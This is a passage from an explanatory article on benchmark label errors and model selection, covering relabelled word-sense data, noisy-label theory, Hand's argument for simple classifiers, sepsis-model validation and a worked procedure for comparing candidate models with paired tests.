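| SANDWiCH (specialised) | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% | −1.4 |
| ConSeC (specialised) | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% | +3.1 |
| ESCHER (specialised) | 77.7% | 80.8% | 81.4% | +3.7 |
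| BEM (specialised) | 76.6% | 79.3% | 79.7% | +3.1 |

SANDWiCH ranked first of the 11 systems compared on the 2017 key and sixth on the 2026 key. A buyer who relied on the published labels would have picked the wrong system, as the 2021 study warned, but in this case it was the specialised one. The 2026 corrections turned 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. For ConSeC, the counts were 113 and 79.

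#### Whether the corrections favoured language models

Language models helped choose which items to correct, so this pattern could be partly an artefact. Philippov and colleagues ran eight versions of GPT-5.5 on 4,917 items and flagged the 363 on which at least six gave answers that differed from the 2022 key. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed these items without seeing the recorded answer or any model's answer, although the interface highlighted senses that earlier annotators or models had found plausible. A sense needed two of the three votes to be accepted. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. The researchers acknowledge that every change moved a label towards a reading that at least one frontier model had preferred.

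Two results suggest that the selection doesn't explain the whole pattern. Claude Fable 5 came out after the flagging and still gained 3.3 points from the 2026 corrections, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5 and at most 0.7 for the specialised systems. The 2022 corrections are stronger evidence because they predate all of these language models. They raised the language models' scores by 4.8 to 6.9 points and those of ConSeC, ESCHER and BEM by 2.4 to 3.1, but lowered SANDWiCH's by half a point.

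GPT-5.5 may have gained more than the two "mini" models because it is more accurate. A more accurate model gains more from any valid correction, since it is more likely to have had the right answer already. The larger gain therefore doesn't show that large size protects a model from label errors. The study does show that small size doesn't protect a model, because the specialised systems gained least from the corrections, and they should have gained most if small models didn't pick up the annotators' habits.

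#### The same small systems with repaired training labels

Philippov and colleagues also tested the training-label explanation while holding size fixed. They used GPT-5.5 to relabel all 226,036 marked words in SemCor, which cost $866, and the new labels differed from the originals for 21.3% of the words. They then retrained BEM, ESCHER and ConSeC on the new labels without changing anything else.

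| System | SemCor labels used in training | 2017 key | 2022 key |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | original | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| BEM | relabelled | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| ConSeC | original | 81.6% | 82.3% |
| ConSeC | relabelled | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| Glite LENS | original | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| Glite LENS | relabelled | 83.6% | 87.4% |

The systems improved even on the 2017 key, which people had written without help from any of these models. They improved because they became less biased toward a word's first dictionary sense, which is usually its most common one. SemCor's annotators had chosen that sense 73.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 chose it 68.1% of the time. After retraining, the three systems gained 12 to 18 points on words whose correct sense was not the first, and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on the others. Small models had therefore learned the annotators' habit, which they should largely have missed if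 the capacity explanation were right.

Glite LENS is a 2026 redesign of BEM by the same researchers. If newer designs learn more of the labellers' mistakes, cleaning the training labels should widen its lead over BEM. On the 2022 key, its lead instead shrank from 5 points with the original training labels to 4 with the repaired ones. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the researchers trained LENS just once on the original labels and it differs from BEM in more than size.

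These results change the advice to prefer simpler models. It is more useful for a buyer to ask whether a model was trained on the labels now in doubt, or on others produced in the same way. On ImageNet, too, corrected labels helped multimodal language models far more than supervised classifiers. Kisel and colleagues likewise found in their earlier partial relabelling that models trained without ImageNet's labels ranked highest on the images where old and new labels disagreed. But training on the original labels doesn't make a model the worse choice overall, since EVA-02 was trained on them and still leads on the corrected ones.

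### Training one design at several sizes

To settle the size question, researchers could train the same few designs, each at several sizes, once on labels with ordinary human errors and once on corrected labels. They would choose settings on separate clean data, so that no model gained from being tuned to the errors, and score every model on labels that people had checked without seeing a model's suggestions. If the capacity explanation is right, the larger models' lead should shrink or reverse when the training labels contain errors, and the larger models should repeat more of the annotators' particular mistakes on new examples.

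The best support for smaller models comes from Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*. They trained networks of different widths (the number of units in each layer) on labels with artificial errors. With few errors, wider networks generally had lower test loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. With enough errors, test loss fell as width increased but rose again at the largest widths, so a medium-width network did best.

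They explain this with a simple linear network that has d inputs, p hidden units and n training examples, where the noise in the labels has variance σ². Its test error is the sum of three parts:

- bias, the error from being unable to represent the right answer, which falls as the network widens
- variance from the random draw of data and starting weights, which rises and then falls
- variance from label noise, which keeps rising.

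The noise part is proportional to κ = σ² / (n/d), the noise relative to the amount of data. With light regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the formula gives 0.42κ when the network has half as many hidden units as inputs, 0.71κ when it has the same number and 0.97κ when it has four times as many. The other two parts shrink towards zero as the network widens, so a very wide network's error is about κ. Always answering zero gives an error of 1, so if κ is above 1, a very wide network does worse than that, and a narrower one does better.

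More data lowers κ in the formula, so a larger training set should avoid the problem. Xue and colleagues confirmed this on real networks with 60% of the labels wrong. The widest networks did worse when they trained on a twentieth of the data, but not when they trained on half of MNIST or a fifth of CIFAR-10. Patterned errors did more harm than random ones on CIFAR-10. At 40% noise, the late rise in loss appeared only with patterned errors, and with the full training set and ordinary regularisation it could appear at 30%. Stronger regularisation made the rise worse, because it helped medium-sized networks more than large ones.

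Smaller models can do better, but the lowest noise level at which Xue and colleagues saw this was 20%. ImageNet's validation labels have about 12% noise, and its training set has over a million images. A small company with a few thousand examples and hurried annotators works in conditions closer to those in which a medium-sized network did best.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, ran a similar experiment and found that larger networks generally did better. They trained networks with 17 to 4,097 hidden units to add two numbers modulo 113, meaning that the sum starts again from zero at 113. They replaced a share of the training answers with random wrong ones and kept the test answers correct. Test accuracy was worst for networks just large enough to memorise every training answer, including the wrong ones. Beyond that size, accuracy rose or levelled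 off as the networks grew.

The larger networks memorised the wrong answers and learned the rule at the same time. Each hidden unit's weights followed a wave pattern, and when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit, networks trained on 80% wrong answers became almost perfectly accurate. The networks memorised the wrong answers slightly before the right ones, the opposite of what Arpit and colleagues had reported, which Liu and Lu attribute partly to processing the whole training set at each step. Modular addition has one exact rule and the errors in the training data were random, so the experiment shows that memorising errors need not spoil a large model, but not what happens when the errors look like part of the rule.

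Training a large model on a smaller model's labels gets closer to that situation, because the smaller model's mistakes follow patterns. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), larger language models repeated fewer of the supervising model's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had the capacity to copy them all. Their earlier training on large amounts of other text may have taught them better answers than the supervisor's. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) summarises later theory, which predicts that a student model inherits its teacher's errors where the two represent the data in the same way and reduces them elsewhere. If the same holds for human labels, a model is most likely to learn annotators' mistakes when they follow distinctions the model also makes, such as those between look-alike categories.

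Few experiments on model size use labels that people got wrong. One is *NoiseBench* (2024), in which models find names of people, places and organisations in text after training on labels from crowd workers, automatic rules and a language model. With continued training, a large model and a much smaller one memorised the wrong labels in the same pattern. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) varies the amount of data instead of model size. Adding 10 wrongly labelled examples for every 100 correct ones lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.0% to 77.3%, while a model trained on all of ImageNet was almost unaffected by wrong labels.

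Researchers still run the size experiment with artificial errors. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) uses a CIFAR-10 network at 13 widths, with 20% of the training labels wrong. Repeating the experiment with human errors would now be fairly easy in word-sense disambiguation, because Philippov and colleagues have released the original and relabelled versions of SemCor, matched word for word. Researchers could train one design at four or five sizes on each version and score all the models on the 2022 key, which was written without using any current model.

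## Checking labels and testing on outside data before choosing a model

Correcting a benchmark's labels makes its scores more accurate but doesn't show whether the results hold on other data. This matters to anyone choosing a model for a real task, because the task may differ from the benchmark even if every label is right.

Most test sets are held-out splits, which are random parts of the developers' own data. They come from the same place and period as the training data, and usually the same people or rules labelled them. External validation tests a finished model on data from another place, time or population. A held-out split can show that a model has memorised its training examples, but only external validation can show that it has learned a pattern that holds at one hospital but not at another.

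Label correction and external validation catch different problems, so neither replaces the other. A developer could correct every label in a Boston hospital's test set and still not know how well the model would work in Texas. If the Texas hospital records an illness by the same faulty rule as the Boston hospital, a model that has learned the rule will also score well on the Texas labels.

A model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows both problems. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's health system. They measured its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that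 the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The model raised alerts on 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

Much of the gap comes from the labels. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic's developers counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Clinicians miss some cases, so the model learned to predict the sepsis they were already recognising. The researchers used a stricter definition and ignored scores the model gave after a clinician had intervened.

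The model's performance also depends on the hospital. Across nine hospitals, it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations in which the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83.

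### Hand's argument against small gains

Epic's first model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and turns the total into a probability. It is one of the simplest methods in use, so simplicity alone doesn't make a model work well on outside data. The best-known argument for simple models, made by Hand (2006) in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, is that complex classifiers improve on simple ones by small amounts, and that the differences between the laboratory and real use are often large enough to outweigh those gains.

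David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, picked ten standard data sets at random. For each, he compared the best published error rate with that of linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that separates categories with straight boundaries. On every data set, the old method achieved at least 85% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common category. The table shows five of the ten data sets, and its last column gives the measure that a critic preferred.

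| Data set | Commonest category | Linear method | Best method | Share of the gain from the linear method | Linear method's errors ÷ best method's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 76.0% wrong | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 |
| Satimage | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 89% | 1.9 |
| Vehicle | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% | 1.5 |
| Pima | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Heart Cleveland | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

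Hand's most telling example of a disappearing gain comes from a British bank's personal loans between 1993 and 1997. He built a linear classifier and a decision tree on 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers, then applied both to other customers in the order in which they had borrowed. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade at about the 40,000th customer. Because the loans ran for 24 months, the bank couldn't have known how the first 5,000 had turned out, and so couldn't have started using the tree, until about the time its lead began to fade.

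Label errors do harm when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 20%, and 5% of its records show the wrong outcome. An applicant whose true risk is p then appears to have a risk of 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p). This reaches 20% when the true risk is only 16.7%, so the bank turns away people it meant to accept. With a cut-off of 50%, the errors wouldn't move the boundary. Hand adds that mislabelling shrinks the differences between applicants' apparent risks, which makes the fine detail that a complex model is meant to capture harder to estimate.

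A model may also be built for the wrong goal. Developers often fit a model using one measure and compare it with other models using a second, while the user cares about a third, such as profit. Definitions can also change. Banks commonly count customers as defaulting when they are three months behind on payments, but could reasonably switch to four. Hand saw little point in refining a model to match a definition that may change.

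### The published replies

The journal printed four replies. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, accepted nearly all of Hand's premises but rejected his conclusion. He pointed out that on six of the ten data sets the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best one, and that a post office whose address reader makes twice as many errors pays twice as much to handle misdirected mail. Hand replied in his *Rejoinder* (2006) that the ratio of error rates was the right measure for the post office, where handwriting presumably changes slowly, but that he wouldn't trust even a tenfold cut in a tiny error rate if the population might shift.

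Friedman's stronger objection is that modern methods let users adjust how closely they fit the data (regularisation), so a user who expects the population to change can make a complex method behave as simply as necessary. Old methods impose a fixed amount of regularisation, which may be too little. Hand agreed, but pointed out that users seldom know how much extra to apply. Friedman's objection weakens the case for old methods, but not the warning that a small lead on past data may not hold if the population changes.

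Gayler (2006) replied in another *Comment*, drawing on credit-scoring practice. When a lender starts using a model, the model's oldest data is commonly three years old, and the lender may keep using the model for three years or more. Credit scorers therefore prefer a model that degrades slowly to one that fits best. Gayler suggests a compromise in which a linear model is fitted first and then a tree is fitted to its errors, so that most of the prediction comes from the steadier linear model.

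Stine (2006), also in a *Comment*, thought Hand had offered too few real cases of complex models failing. Stine's own example was a model for choosing job applicants. It took two years to learn which employees had succeeded, and by then the economy and the applicants had changed. The company had also redesigned its application form around the questions that were useful to the model, which probably changed the answers. Stine doubted that any model would have predicted well after these changes, so the case is a stronger reason to test on recent data than to choose a simple model.

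Holte (2006) argues in *Elaboration on Two Points* that unknown misclassification costs are easier to deal with than Hand suggested. A user can plot each model's expected cost for every possible mix of costs and category sizes, and see where one model becomes better than another. On a set of Japanese credit applications, a one-question decision tree had a lower expected cost than a full tree on one side of the point where their plots crossed, and a higher expected cost on the other. Holte still advised starting with the simplest rule and moving on only if it proves inadequate.

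### Logistic regression against machine learning in medicine

Medical researchers have tested Hand's claim more often than researchers in most fields, because they routinely compare new methods with logistic regression. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies published in 2016 and 2017, whose median size was 1,250 patients. They extracted 282 comparisons of AUC and checked each for five sources of bias, such as giving the two methods different inputs or tuning a model on the data used to test it.

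In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference was zero. Machine learning was ahead only in the other 137, where the risk of bias was higher. Its average lead there was 0.34 on the logit scale, which would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81.

The estimated difference of zero has a margin of error. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, the estimate is compatible with anything from about 0.71 to 0.78 for machine learning, and a gain of 0.03 could matter to a hospital. The review also excluded images and other data with very many measurements, where complex models do best, so it offers little evidence about photographs or text. Only 7 of the 71 studies used any form of external validation, and 56 did not report on calibration, which is whether, for example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk actually have the condition.

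Later comparisons are mixed. *Peripheral endocrine–nutritional machine learning signature predicts short-term response to neoadjuvant immunochemotherapy* compares ten algorithms on 738 patients with stomach cancer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* pools studies of a complication of stomach surgery. *Risk prediction models for inadequate bowel preparation before colonoscopy* pools studies of a common reason that bowel examinations fail. The sepsis row comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

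| Prediction | Test data | AUC, logistic regression or similar | AUC, more complex models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour response to treatment | external | 0.830 | 0.770 to 0.814 |
| Leak after stomach surgery | external (4 regression studies, 2 machine-learning) | 0.775 | 0.846 |
| Poor bowel preparation | internal (18 mostly logistic models, 13 machine-learning) | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Sepsis at four US health systems | patients seen after installation | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

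In the tumour study, models that combine many decision trees scored 0.98 to 0.99 on their training data, but their scores fell by 0.18 to 0.20 on outside patients, while logistic regression's fell by 0.04. A buyer who saw only the training scores would have ranked the methods in the wrong order. The surgery result favours complex models, but it compares different studies of different patients, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

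The sepsis study is the best evidence for a complex model. Epic's second version, which combines many small decision trees, beat the first version at every site and every alert threshold across 227,091 hospital visits. But complexity may not be the reason, because each site had tuned the new model on its own past patients, and Epic had also addressed faults in the old one, which used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not test the new model without local tuning.

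Even the best-performing model needed checking at each hospital. The score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so one hospital's alert threshold would have been badly wrong at the other. Between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The model did better at Emory than in Oregon when judged once per hospital visit (0.90 against 0.85), but worse when judged on every score it produced during a stay (0.76 against 0.79).

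A model whose performance drops sharply on outside data can still be the best choice. *Predicting High-Risk Colorectal Polyps in African Americans Using Pre-Colonoscopy Clinical Features* (2026) describes a neural network whose AUC fell from 0.776 to 0.67 on patients from a later period. The AUCs of the seven other methods changed little, but they had started at only 0.54 to 0.59, so the network probably still led.

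Scores from different studies are a poor guide to choosing a method. Across 30 reviews and studies, *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) finds that logistic regression typically scores 0.78 to 0.80 and boosted trees 0.83 to 0.87, but warns that the diseases, patients and inputs also differed. A simple model with a long record is more useful for checking other people's claims. For live births after fertility treatment, regression models reach 0.62 to 0.73. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) concludes that a model with a reported score of 0.97 must be predicting something easier or using information it shouldn't have.

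External validation is still rare. In *Prediction models for post-induction hypotension in patients undergoing general anesthesia*, only one of 17 models was tested at a different institution, where its AUC was 0.654.

TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in the *BMJ* in 2024, is meant to expose such gaps. It covers papers on clinical prediction models, whether they use regression or machine learning. Authors who follow it report where and when they collected the data, how they defined the outcome and who judged it, how they handled missing values, and how the patients used for testing differed from those used for development. It is a reporting standard with no minimum score, so a paper can meet every item and still describe a poor model. But a buyer can use the items as questions for a vendor, and the answers on outcome labels and test patients would have revealed both problems with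 Epic's first model.

### A procedure for choosing a model

Suppose a company wants a model that picks out formal complaints from its customer emails. Its staff labelled each email when it arrived, and some of those labels are wrong.

1. Draw the test items from the place of use. The company takes 2,000 emails at random from recent months, all later than any email used for training or tuning. It keeps the odd and badly written ones, since the model will have to handle them.

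2. Have experts label a random part twice. Two experienced complaints handlers each label the same 200 emails without seeing the staff's labels, and then settle their differences. If each of them errs independently on 5% of emails, they will differ on about 19 and make the same mistake on fewer than one. Say they find that 16 of the 200 staff labels are wrong. The error rate is then about 8%, and plausibly anywhere from 5% to 13%.

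3. Score every candidate, including the simple ones. The list should have the model now in use, a keyword search, logistic regression and the rule "never a complaint", as well as the large language models. The company decides beforehand how much worse a missed complaint is than a false alarm, and sets each model's threshold on other emails. In this example, the two finalists are logistic regression and a large language model, and mistakes of both kinds cost the same.

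4. Recheck the items on which the finalists disagree. They give different answers on 180 emails, and the experts label all 180 without seeing either answer.

5. Test the paired difference, which means comparing the models email by email instead of comparing two overall scores.

6. Choose the simpler model if the other's lead is within the uncertainty.

#### Why the 180 disagreements are enough

Both models give the same answer on the other 1,820 emails, so correcting a label there changes both scores equally and can't affect the gap between them.

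By the staff's labels, the language model is right on 105 of the 180 emails and logistic regression on 75, a gap of 30 emails, or 1.5 points. The experts find that 24 of the 180 labels are wrong. Eighteen of these errors had caused the language model to be wrongly marked right, and six had done the same for logistic regression, perhaps because the language model had learned the staff's habits in training. With the labels corrected, the language model is right on 93 emails and logistic regression on 87, a gap of 6 emails, or 0.3 points.

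If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 105 to 75 would come up about 3% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 93 to 87 about 70% of the time. With the staff's labels, the company would have announced a statistically significant win for the language model. The test accounts only for chance in which emails were sampled and treats the labels as correct, so it can't detect labels that favour one model.

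The 95% range for the corrected gap runs from about 1.0 points in favour of logistic regression to 1.6 points in favour of the language model. Treating the two scores as coming from separate samples would ignore that both models were tested on the same emails, which would widen the range by about two fifths for models that are right about 90% of the time.

The reasons to prefer logistic regression here are that it costs less to run, its decisions are easier to explain, and Hand and Gayler give reasons to expect it to lose accuracy more slowly over time. This preference doesn't depend on the claim that smaller models do better on corrected labels, for which the evidence is weak. If a gain of 1.6 points would be worth a lot of money, though, the company should collect more emails before deciding.

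The 180 labels show which model is better but not whether either is good enough, because both could be missing the same complaints among the other 1,820 emails. The 200 randomly chosen emails that the experts labelled can reveal such shared errors, since the models will agree on about 182 of them.

### How many labels a choice needs

The company can save most of the labelling by running the finalists first and labelling only the emails on which they disagree. If the models disagree on 9% of emails, the company needs about 7,000 emails to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of one point, but only about 630 of them need labels for the comparison. This is consistent with the advice to label more examples once each.

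The company may not need expert labels for all 180 disagreements in the example. Once either model has won 91, the rest can't change which one leads on these emails. The experts would reach that point after about 175 labels on average if the final count were 93 to 87, which saves almost no work, but after about 117 if it were 140 to 40. The company still has to ask whether the lead would hold on other emails.

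The saving disappears if the company also cares about the models' confidence. Many firms let a model act alone on the cases it is most confident about and send the rest to staff, which is called selective prediction. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, shows that two models with identical answers, and therefore equal accuracy, can then differ in value. Say both answer "not a complaint" to two emails, but model A is more confident about the first and model B about the second, so each acts alone on a different email. If only the first email is really a complaint, B is the better choice because staff won't check A's mistake. If only the second is, A is better.

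Kuboyama measured how many labels are needed to determine which model wins, regardless of the remaining labels. In 108 comparisons on nine data sets, labelling the examples on which the models disagreed always determined the winner by accuracy, but never by a score that counts confident errors more heavily. For that score, the smallest sufficient set of labels averaged 56% to 57% of the data, even assuming one knows in advance which labels to read. Labelling 20% of the data was provably insufficient in 96 of the comparisons. With pretrained image classifiers, finding the exact winner took 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels, and accepting a near-tie reduced this to between 50% and 67%.

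A company planning to use selective prediction should therefore expect to label much of its sample. If it can't afford to, it can use the sampling method of Lin, Krever and colleagues to get a range for the corrected score from a limited number of expert reviews.

### The inflated score of the winner

Even with correct labels, the top score among many candidates also tends to overstate the winning model's ability. Suppose 20 models can each solve 80% of tasks of a certain kind, and a benchmark has 500 such tasks. Luck alone will typically shift each score by about 1.8 points. If these shifts were independent across models, the top score would average about 83.3%, but the winner would still solve only 80% of such tasks in use. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Real models tend to fail the same tasks, which makes the effect smaller.

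Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much picking the top scorer inflates the winning score on 14 language-model benchmarks. They repeatedly draw a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, find the model that scores highest on it, and measure how far that score exceeds the same model's score on all the tasks. They scale down the average excess to account for the full benchmark's larger size, then subtract it from the leader's score. The corrections range from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

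On SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 models tied for first at 79.2%. Correcting for luck in which tasks were drawn lowers this to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the correction. The tasks can't reliably separate the 13 models in the leading group. A private test set has the same problem, because its score also depends on which tasks were drawn.

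The simplest remedy is to choose a model on one set of items and score it on another. Xu and colleagues did this to check their method, splitting each benchmark in half 200 times. The first-placed model's score on the half used to select it was off by 2.38 points on average, and by 0.73 after their correction. The email company could compare all its candidates on the first 2,000 emails, then run the paired test between the leader and the best simple model on a fresh batch, so that the luck that helped the leader rank first doesn't carry over into the final comparison.

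Adding test items also reduces the inflation, but slowly. The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so cutting it from 0.9 points to 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified would take about 4,500 tasks instead of 500.
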